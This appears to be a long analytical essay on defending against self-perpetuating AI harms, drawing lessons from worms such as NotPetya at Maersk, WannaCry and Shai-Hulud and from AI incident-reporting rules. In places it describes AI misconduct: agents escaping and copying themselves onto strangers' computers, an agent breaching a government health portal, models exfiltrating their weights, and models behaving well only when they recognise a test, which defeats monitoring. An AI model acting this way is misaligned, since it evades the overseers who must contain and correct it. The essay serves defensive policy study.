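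Defenders can also neutralise a hazard without finding every copy. The Conficker Working Group needed to know which domain names the worm would use, not where all the infected machines were. An AI agent's copies would have a similar weak point if they all relied on one payment account or a few powerful computers.

Somebody has to keep that weak point blocked for as long as usable copies remain. The working group had to handle new domain names every day, and a couple of errors gave Conficker's creators an opportunity. Asghari and colleagues recommended long-term funding for sinkholes because removing the remaining copies takes years.

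If each copy of a self-replicating AI has its own model and doesn't rely on the others, people have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. They also have to keep watching for new copies after the AI seems to be gone. The Emotet malware reappeared more than six months after the police uninstalled it.

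## What resilience does against a continuing harm

Removing a self-perpetuating cause can take years, and resilience lets people keep hospitals, ports and power stations working in the meantime. Some researchers would make resilience the main defence against AI risks, ahead of controls on AI models.

### The case for relying on resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and they want policymakers to prepare for surprises instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society should adapt to AI as well as control it. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) argues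 on more economic grounds that countries good at handling AI accidents may gain more from the technology than countries that get it first.

Their combined case has four premises: people can't prevent every failure, restrictions on the technology are brittle, good defences exist outside the AI model, and society can absorb the harm that gets past them.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the limits of prevention with a fraudulent email. A request for a persuasive message doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, because the criminal plan is in the thief's own software. Jackson relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that two small failures in a complicated system can combine in a way no designer imagined, for example by starting a fire and silencing the alarm. If the system's parts are also closely linked, nobody has time to work out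 what is happening. Companies are now adding fast and unpredictable agents to such systems, so Jackson thinks we should assume AI accidents are inevitable.

Restrictions are brittle because training a model keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one exposes all its users. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows.

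The defences outside the model are familiar. Email filters and browser warnings stop many frauds, whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are asking for. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan use computer worms as a historical example. People responded to worms by paying for reports of software flaws, testing programs automatically, improving operating systems and installing patches more reliably, not by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the process was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading websites.

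As an example of absorbing harm, Bernardi and colleagues point out that collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain rose and then fell as society adapted to cars. Jackson imagines a country that gets advanced AI late but loses 5% less to AI accidents than the country that got it first. If accidents destroy nearly as much value as AI creates, this small difference is enough for the latecomer to eventually overtake the first country.

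### An assumption about the cause

Jackson's example assumes that the damage stays the same. If it instead doubled every three days, like the copies of the shop's agent in the earlier example, the country with 5% less damage would reach the other country's level only about five hours later.

Resilience could therefore fail even if all four premises are true. The argument also requires that the cause of the harm ends by itself, or that people can remove it faster than it spreads.

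Bernardi and colleagues describe a five-step chain in which someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can make the harmful use harder, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage. Nothing in the chain leads from the damage back to another harmful use. Describing a worm would require such a loop, because every machine it infects attacks others. Similarly, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), on measuring resilience to advanced AI, gives resilience to "forecasted shocks" as an example of what to measure, and a shock usually ends.

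Narayanan and Kapoor make the assumption most clearly in their example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They write that if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". That is a reasonable expectation for a robot in a shop, but the owner of an agent that has copied itself onto strangers' computers can't simply shut it down.

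They do mention an agent that escapes and copies itself. They class this as misalignment, meaning that the AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that defences against human attackers, such as better computer security, would also work against an escaped agent.

They could therefore answer that resilience already includes ways of dealing with the cause. Computer worms also copied themselves, and societies coped without banning computers. Restricting new models would not remove a copy that had already escaped. Jackson could add that the RAND paper deliberately leaves out the most extreme scenarios, supports prevention as well as resilience, and recommends "kill switches" for agents that misbehave.

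This is a good answer, but it supports only some kinds of resilience. The measures that Kapoor and Narayanan credit with controlling worms worked mostly by reducing the number of machines that worms could infect, whereas learning to tolerate broken computers would not, alone, have got rid of the worms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their proposals, including the open release of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But even if a government quickly changes its policy on open models, nobody can recall the weights that people have already downloaded.

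### Absorbing damage, slowing spread and speeding removal

Resilience measures are easier to judge if we sort them by what they act on.

| What the measure does | Examples | Value against a one-off harm | Value against a continuing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs damage | Backups, spare capacity, working by hand | High, because people only have to last until they finish the repairs | Falls as reserves run out |
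| Slows spread | Separated networks, varied software, fast patching | Mostly limits how far the first damage reaches | High, because removal has a better chance of keeping up |
| Speeds removal | Monitoring, kill switches, clear authority to disconnect machines | Low once the cause has stopped | High, because it can end the harm |

Suppose each copy of the shop's agent does $10 of damage a day, the copies double every three days, and the shop can bear losses of $10,000 a day. Starting from one copy, the damage reaches that limit after about 30 days. If the owner doubles the shop's reserves so that it can bear $20,000 a day, the shop lasts about 33 days. If the owner instead separates the networks so that the copies take six days to double, the shop lasts about 60 days with its original reserves.

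Slowing the spread can also decide whether removal succeeds. In the earlier example, a team that removed 20% of the copies every day never finished, because the number still grew by 0.8% a day. More backups would not change that rate, but if better-separated networks cut the spread rate by a tenth, the number of copies would fall by 1.5% a day.

Jackson proposes measures of all these kinds. To absorb damage, someone who lets an agent manage their money could keep a second bank account that the agent can't reach, so they can still pay their bills if the agent empties the first. A limit on how many orders an agent can place per hour slows it down. Data centres could learn to shut off one customer's agent without disconnecting everybody else, which would speed removal. But Jackson warns that the operator may be unable to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble, and that emergency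 managers may not know whether they have the authority to cut its power.

The RAND paper doesn't rank these measures by how well they work when a harm continues, which a government with a limited budget would have to do. Generators, paper records and spare computers are easy to buy and to show the public, and they would be useful in an ordinary power cut, but they don't slow the spread of whatever is causing the harm or help people remove it faster.

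### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

The NotPetya worm of 2017 is a useful test because it spread by itself but did not adapt. On 27 June, attackers released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, the standard accounting program for companies doing business in Ukraine. It encrypted the Windows computers it infected, making them unusable. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, the worm crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of the damage within an hour.

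Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports a talk given years later by Adam Banks, who was in charge of the response. Banks ordered staff to shut down the whole network, which took six to eight hours. By then most of the damage was done, and only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

The attack disrupted 17 of the company's port terminals, and Maersk's shipping line briefly could not take new electronic bookings. Some terminals set aside extra storage space for stranded containers, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Even so, Maersk absorbed the damage very well. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that business volume fell by only 20% while the company worked essentially without computers, CIO Dive reported.

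Maersk was worse prepared to rebuild. Windows networks rely on a directory that records who may use which machines, and the worm had destroyed nearly every copy. One survived in Lagos, Nigeria, where a 48-hour power cut had taken the server offline. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company sent its jet to collect it. Banks, who was involved in the recovery, places the surviving copy in Lagos, though some retellings, including Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, put it in Ghana.

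The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* argues that Maersk had no way to recover without backups of the 150 servers that held the directory. But Banks estimated that the Lagos drive saved as much as four weeks, which suggests that the company could have rebuilt the directory without it, though much more slowly.

Microsoft found a way to break the worm's encryption, but it had to be done separately on every device, so Banks decided to rebuild the machines instead. Another 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM helped Maersk's 2,000 technical staff, and sales staff learned to set up PCs so that the technicians could do other work. They planned to send the new software out on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them.

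Snabe said Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He thought this would normally take six months. But Banks says the business took three months to come fully back online.

Accounts of the cost differ too. Maersk's annual report gave a loss of $250 million to $300 million, as quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Banks put the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

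The rebuild worked partly because NotPetya was a fixed program, so what Deloitte's specialists learned about one copy was true of the others and was still true the following week. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* says they took the program apart and could explain within hours how to stop it from infecting the new machines. They also checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days.

Varied software also helped. NotPetya did not infect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or main storage network, so the company still had backups of much of its data. Staff had some trouble finding what they needed because the index to the backups was on an infected server.

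Maersk failed most at slowing the worm's spread. The Cipher Brief points out that the network had no internal barriers, so the worm could run through all of it. Many employees also had more power over their computers than they needed. According to Computer Weekly, Banks guessed that the worm would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if Maersk had already restricted these powers. Nobody can check that guess, but if it is even roughly right, a routine precaution would have done more than the ten-day rebuild.

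### If the attacker had still been active

According to Banks, Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies that the worm hit because they did business with Ukraine. The attackers had no special reason to care whether Maersk recovered, and they did not try to prevent it. The intruders in Barracuda's email gateways, by contrast, changed their malware within days of the company's first fixes.

A similar intruder at Maersk would have made the Lagos drive much harder to use. Anyone who controls a company's directory can give themselves access to the computers that rely on it. Before connecting the drive, staff would have had to search it for accounts the intruder had added, and then keep the intruder away from it. If they had missed something, the intruder might have regained control of all 45,000 PCs after staff rebuilt them.

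Deloitte's analysis would also have gone out of date whenever the intruder changed the malware. Rebuilding quickly would have been riskier, because thousands of helpers were carrying software between offices and setting up machines, and the intruder could have tampered with any of it. Maersk would probably have had to keep its network disconnected longer and rebuild more slowly.

Working by hand would then have become the main problem. A company whose volume drops 20% for ten days loses the equivalent of two days' business. Over a year, it would lose 73 days' business. Staff can work 20-hour days for a short time, as many did at Maersk, but not for a year.

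Maersk also borrowed cloud engineers from companies that had escaped the worm. If a harm is still spreading, such companies may need their engineers themselves and may be reluctant to connect their own equipment to an infected network.

Separated networks and restricted powers would have helped more against this intruder than against NotPetya, because every barrier would have given the defenders another chance to notice and remove it. Varied software would have helped less, because an agent like the experimental AI worm that Guan and colleagues built might have reached systems that NotPetya did not infect. That worm could attack Linux servers as well as Windows computers.

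Maersk could still have survived an active opponent by disconnecting everything, checking each part and reconnecting it only when it was clean. But the ten-day rebuild is evidence of how fast a company can replace its computers when nobody is interfering, and only weak evidence of how fast it could remove such an opponent.

### Keeping containment possible

Absorbing damage becomes more valuable again if it frees people to stop the cause. If a country has only a few days' food in its shops, its leaders will hesitate to shut down the networks that deliver more, even to contain a dangerous AI. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power for use during a shutdown. Leaders who expect people to get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

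Gruetzemacher also wants to protect the physical means of containment. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Resilience could turn some of the impossible cases into extremely costly ones. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them from working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission. Power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override, and restarting a station could require two people to be present.

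These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, such as a computer's need for electricity to run a model. Those limits would apply to the AI however clever it was, so people don't have to outwit it.

It is hard to make sure that no other route remains. Gruetzemacher says that experts would need an exhaustive list of the conditions under which people could still regain control, and is unsure which organisation could manage such an effort. The examples also assume that systems now considered secure would stay secure against a superintelligent AI. An off switch is no use if the AI persuades the person guarding the switch or has already moved to a place with its own generator.

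Another part of the proposal works badly for harms that grow quickly. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should restrict critical infrastructure once an incident has done about as much damage as the restrictions would. That is sensible if the harm grows slowly. But if the damage is doubling every three days, a government that waits until that point will face twice as much damage three days later, and more copies to remove. It would do better to compare the damage from imposing restrictions now with the damage it expects if it waits.

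*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats resilience as one of three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Humanity dies out only if all three fail. If each layer fails one time in ten when it is needed, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. Halving the failure rate of any layer halves that chance, so a good layer is not a reason to neglect the others.

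Their "resilience" is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because they mostly count slowing and removing a cause as response. It is also the layer that a continuing cause weakens most. For example, a group of survivors with a 90% chance of getting through each year has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

### One-off disasters beyond recovery

The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from the birds, hit the Earth once, 66 million years ago. The explosion was soon over and the dust eventually settled, but most species did not survive the cold and dark in between. Nobody could contain or remove a similar asteroid after it hit. People could only deflect it beforehand or store enough food to outlast the darkness. Absorbing damage is the only form of resilience that can help against a disaster like this, and it might not be enough.

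AI could also cause one-off losses that nobody can repair. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. People whose backups were on the same devices could not restore their data, even if the agent stopped immediately afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor see such concentration of power as a larger problem than the accident, and they recommend decentralisation so that no single agent can reach everything.

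Maersk depended on luck for the same reason. One copy of its directory survived NotPetya because a power cut had taken it offline. Without the power cut, NotPetya could have destroyed that copy too, and deleting the malware from every machine would not have brought the directory back.

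## Learning after failure when the hazard also changes

Investigators can spend a year on an air crash because the crash is over. The wreckage doesn't change while they study it, and if they find that a part cracked, airlines can replace that part on every aircraft of the same type. People have to learn from a self-perpetuating harm while it is still going on, and the cause may have changed by the time they can apply what they learned.

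The best-known arguments about learning from failure concern a different difficulty, which is that some failures might leave nobody able to learn.

### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He called the alternative "trial without error", a rule that nobody may introduce anything until they have shown it is harmless. Such a rule would keep old dangers in place, because nobody would discover safer replacements.

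Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience, and counted learning after failure as part of resilience, along with bouncing back. In an Econlib article, he and Adam Wildavsky compared what each strategy requires. To prevent a harm, people have to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. To recover from harms they did not foresee, they need general resources such as wealth, knowledge, energy and working organisations. The Wildavskys concluded that people often cannot meet the requirements for prevention, while rich societies keep adding to the resources for recovery.

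Wildavsky attached conditions to relying on resilience, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his book. He preferred anticipation when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If they have only one, he thought they should still rely mostly on resilience, because a precaution against a danger they misunderstand may do more harm than good. He wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses". The risks also had to fall on parts of a system so that the whole could adapt, as when one company fails and its competitors learn from it. Backups were useful only if whatever broke a part did not break its backup too.

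A decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a society so distrustful of its institutions, or so threatened, that the slightest error might spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People there would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

Self-copying causes make the requirement for small doses harder to meet. One copy of the shop's agent is about the smallest possible trial, but if the copies double every three days, there are 1,024 of them after a month. The person running the trial chooses only the first dose. The risk also spreads beyond one part of the system, because the copies run on other people's machines.

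Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep arriving, the new things must do more good than harm. Short replied that many of those hazards already existed and that scientists had discovered them through careful monitoring, some of which governments had set up in anticipation of trouble. Short also pointed out that the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who hoped to gain from the trial.

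Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked in *Averting Catastrophe* whether luck or deliberate protection explained why nuclear power and toxic chemicals had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. A good safety record could result from either, so it is weaker support for trial and error than Wildavsky took it to be.

### When nobody is left to learn

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential risk threatens to wipe out humanity or to permanently and drastically reduce what it can achieve. Bostrom called the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, "unworkable" for such risks, because people would have to pay for prevention without ever having seen such a disaster.

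Bostrom also listed disasters that humanity has learned to manage by trial and error. They include one-off harms, such as earthquakes and the Chernobyl accident, and self-perpetuating ones, such as smallpox, influenza and AIDS. He distinguishes disasters by whether humanity survives them, and self-perpetuating harms can be of either kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, applied a similar argument to AI in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that developers must align a sufficiently powerful AI on the "first critical try", because if an AI has the wrong aims and is capable enough to kill everyone, nobody gets to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to learn from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects much of what they learn not to carry over. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and others may return after an initial patch suppresses them. He does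 not think the task is impossible, and writes that people with unlimited retries would work it out within a hundred years.

To get round this, he considers provoking the dangerous problems early, in systems too weak to do much harm. He thinks this sounds hard, because researchers would have to foresee all the serious problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system.

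Whether people can keep learning from AI failures depends largely on whether there is a level of AI ability beyond which a single failure is fatal, and on how suddenly developers would reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually enough for people to adjust. Humanity's survival of every AI failure so far is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he also expects people to survive the failures of weaker systems.

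Self-perpetuation is a separate problem because a failure can leave almost everyone alive and able to act, and still continue. Nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm after defenders had had six years to learn how to fight it. People in that position can try again, but the first failure continues while they do.

People facing a hazard that changes can still do well if they keep learning. Advisers to the World Health Organization choose strains for the flu vaccine twice a year, once for each hemisphere, because the virus keeps changing. Manufacturers need about six months to make the doses, so the advisers have to forecast which strains will be spreading by then. The main strain for the winter of 2014–15 changed after they had chosen, and that season's vaccine cut Americans' risk of needing a doctor for flu by only about 19%, compared with 40% to 60% in a good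 year.

### Five conditions for learning after failure

Learning after failure works to the extent that:

1. people notice the failure and trace its cause;
2. they can still act on what they learn;
3. the hazard stays similar enough for the lesson to apply;
4. the fix arrives before the next failure;
5. publishing the lesson helps defenders more than it helps the hazard.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about people's ability to act. An air crash usually meets all five conditions. Everybody knows it happened, most aircraft of that type are still flying safely, and a cracked part does not change after the accident report comes out.

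A changing hazard turns the timing into a race. Suppose a new version appears every *V* days, each fix works against only one version, and a fix takes *T* days to reach the machines that need it. The share of the time for which people have protection is then

1 − *T*/*V*

and it is zero if *T* is longer than *V*. If a new version appears every 60 days and the fix takes 45, people have protection a quarter of the time. If the versions start coming every 30 days, the same defenders doing the same work have no protection at all.

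| Case | What went well | Where learning fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Experts understood it within days, and no new version followed | Programmers kept making the same kind of mistake |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | A patch existed before either attack | Many had not installed it, and NotPetya had another way to spread |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | GitHub removed infected packages quickly | A changed version arrived before an important fix |
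| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | The reported direct effects were minor | The government heard about it months later |

### The Morris worm

Administrators noticed Morris's worm on the night of 2 November 1988 because their computers slowed drastically. The worm usually checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris had programmed it to install another anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how quickly the copies would accumulate.

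Teams at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the worm apart and sent out fixes. Some sites did not get the fixes in time because they had disconnected from the network to escape the worm. Because of this confusion, the Pentagon's research agency set up and paid for the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center, within weeks, so that administrators would know whom to call next time.

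Officials were already worried that the wrong people would learn from the worm. The US government's National Computer Security Center asked Purdue University to remove the worm's reconstructed code from its computers so that nobody could reuse it.

The fixes lasted because the worm's code did not change and Morris did not release another worm. One of the flaws the worm exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites other parts of memory, which can let an attacker take control. Administrators closed that hole in 1988, but programmers kept making the same kind of mistake, and Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 both got in through buffer overflows in other programs.

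### WannaCry and the patch that people had not installed

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. The worm struck 59 days later, on 12 May. Someone had found, traced and fixed the flaw before the failure, which is about as favourable a start as defenders can expect.

Microsoft's patch was not enough to protect England's health service. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling hospitals to install the patch. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, according to the National Audit Office. To install a patch, a hospital may have to test it with old medical equipment and take machines out of use, so *T* depends more on thousands of local decisions than on how fast Microsoft works.

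NotPetya spread 46 days after WannaCry, using the same flaw. By then the need to patch it had been front-page news around the world, so companies had little excuse for not knowing. But NotPetya could also collect login details from an infected computer's memory and use them to get into other computers, including patched ones. A company that had learned from WannaCry and patched all but one of its computers could therefore still lose most of them.

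In May, a security researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. NotPetya, which struck in June, made no such check, so the same method could not stop it.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program before and after. This used to take skill and time, but the experimental AI worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out attacks from newly published security notices by itself, so defenders may have to install fixes much sooner. OpenAI uses Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which advanced AI can help people strengthen important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. That hope is reasonable, and a head start is worth giving defenders, but many of Microsoft's customers did not install a patch in the 59 days they had in 2017.

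### Shai-Hulud comes back

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public library where programmers download ready-made code in packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login details and posted them online. If it found the programmer's npm login details, it used them to add itself to other packages the programmer maintained, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

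After the first outbreak, in mid-September 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and announced stricter publishing rules. These included plans to phase out an old type of login token that stayed valid until someone cancelled it, which made it valuable to attackers.

A new version appeared in late November and affected nearly 800 packages. It ran before a package finished installing, rather than afterwards as the first version had, so it reached more of the automated systems that companies use to build software. It also gave random names to the online folders where it put stolen login details, which had all had the same name in the first version. Investigators could still search for the boastful description it gave the folders. If the new version found nothing to steal and no way to spread, it tried to delete the user's files.

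GitHub had planned to cancel the remaining old tokens on 9 December. The fix therefore took about twelve weeks, while the next version of the worm appeared after about ten. Cancelling the tokens earlier would have left the worm fewer login details to use, but would not have stopped it completely, because it could also steal other kinds. At the end of December researchers found a third version in a single package. It had barely spread, and they suspected that its makers were testing it.

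People made all these changes. Shai-Hulud's makers needed weeks to prepare each version, while the intruders in Barracuda's email gateways needed only days. An AI agent that could rewrite its own methods might need even less time, and GitHub would then have to decide on new rules, warn millions of programmers and enforce the rules within that time.

GitHub controlled the library, so once its staff recognised an infected package, they could remove it for everybody. This was much better than having to ask the owners of thousands of separate machines to clean them.

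### Three months before the government knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The people responsible for the portal most needed the lesson, but for about three months they had no reason to look for the agent's way in or for anything it had left behind. Noticing a failure helps little unless someone who can act on it finds out. OpenAI's failed first clean-up in July had the same weakness, since the leaders in charge had not heard what some of their colleagues already knew about the agents' message board.

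Nothing public suggests that the agent in the Medicare case copied itself or kept its access, so the reporting delay may have done little harm. The same delay would have been disastrous if the harm had been self-perpetuating. An agent whose copies doubled every three days would go through 30 doublings in three months, reaching about a billion copies if there were that many computers to take over.

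### Learning from use and from reports

AI developers and lawmakers have their own ways of learning from failure. Some of these also require evidence before a model's release.

| Measure | What happens after a failure | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer can fix the model or cancel the next stage | Earlier stages went acceptably |
| California's SB 53 | The developer reports the most serious incidents | Large developers publish a safety plan and summaries of their risk assessments |
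| The EU's code of practice | The developer reports serious incidents and sends updates | The developer judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Not their main purpose | Developers show that their safeguards are good enough |

Releasing a model in stages applies Wildavsky's idea of small doses to AI. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and larger ones in May, August and November, and watching for misuse in between. If it had found serious misuse in June, it could have withheld the remaining two versions, but it could not have recalled the two already published because their weights were public. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can learn more safely because it can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

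California lawmakers first tried to require more precautions in advance. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models prepare a safety plan and a way to fully shut the model down before training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AEI, a US think tank, drew on *Searching for Safety* to argue against the bill, objecting that the bill assumed a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. The governor vetoed the bill.

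California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

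Requiring reports only when someone is hurt makes sense for one-off harms, because it spares the state from collecting reports about harmless accidents. It works badly for self-perpetuating harms, because a report would be most useful before anyone is hurt, for example when an agent has quietly installed itself on 30 strangers' computers but has not yet injured anyone.

The European Union's rules are better designed for this case. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including a model copying out its own weights. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. If copies double every three days, one copy becomes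 about three after five days and 32 after the 15 days California allows. Both deadlines are counted from when the developer discovers the incident, so slow detection can easily add more delay than either deadline allows.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress build national rules on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was unimpressed and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The dispute is relevant to learning because a company that reports on itself initially decides what counts as a failure.

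### Evidence before the next step

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development. Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Unlike a reporting duty, this proposal would have companies provide evidence before anything has gone wrong.

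The companies would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging this over a long text gives the loss *L*, and

perplexity = *e*ᴸ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

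One attraction of a perplexity limit is that it would cover gains from better methods as well as from more computing power, since both can lower perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from METR who preferred it to a limit on computing power for that reason. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one such measure.

Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but did not think loss alone could support a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. A company could therefore make a model more capable in that later stage without changing its loss.

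In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate this gap from open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take nearly two under a limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

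Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more about the measure than about the principle. Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because developers would have to use evidence from models below the limit to justify a model above it. Small steps help if problems grow gradually with ability, but they help less if a model learns to behave well when it recognises a test. Apollo Research already could not rely on its results for Claude 4.6 for that reason. A milestone in monitoring is convincing only if the monitors can catch a model that is trying to avoid them.

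Limiting the most capable models would also do nothing about small ones, such as the 9-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested, which is far from the frontier that Altman and Brockman want to pace. For a self-copying agent, the relevant evidence is whether it can copy itself faster than a competent team can remove the copies. The developer of an open-weight model could test this before deciding whether to publish the weights.
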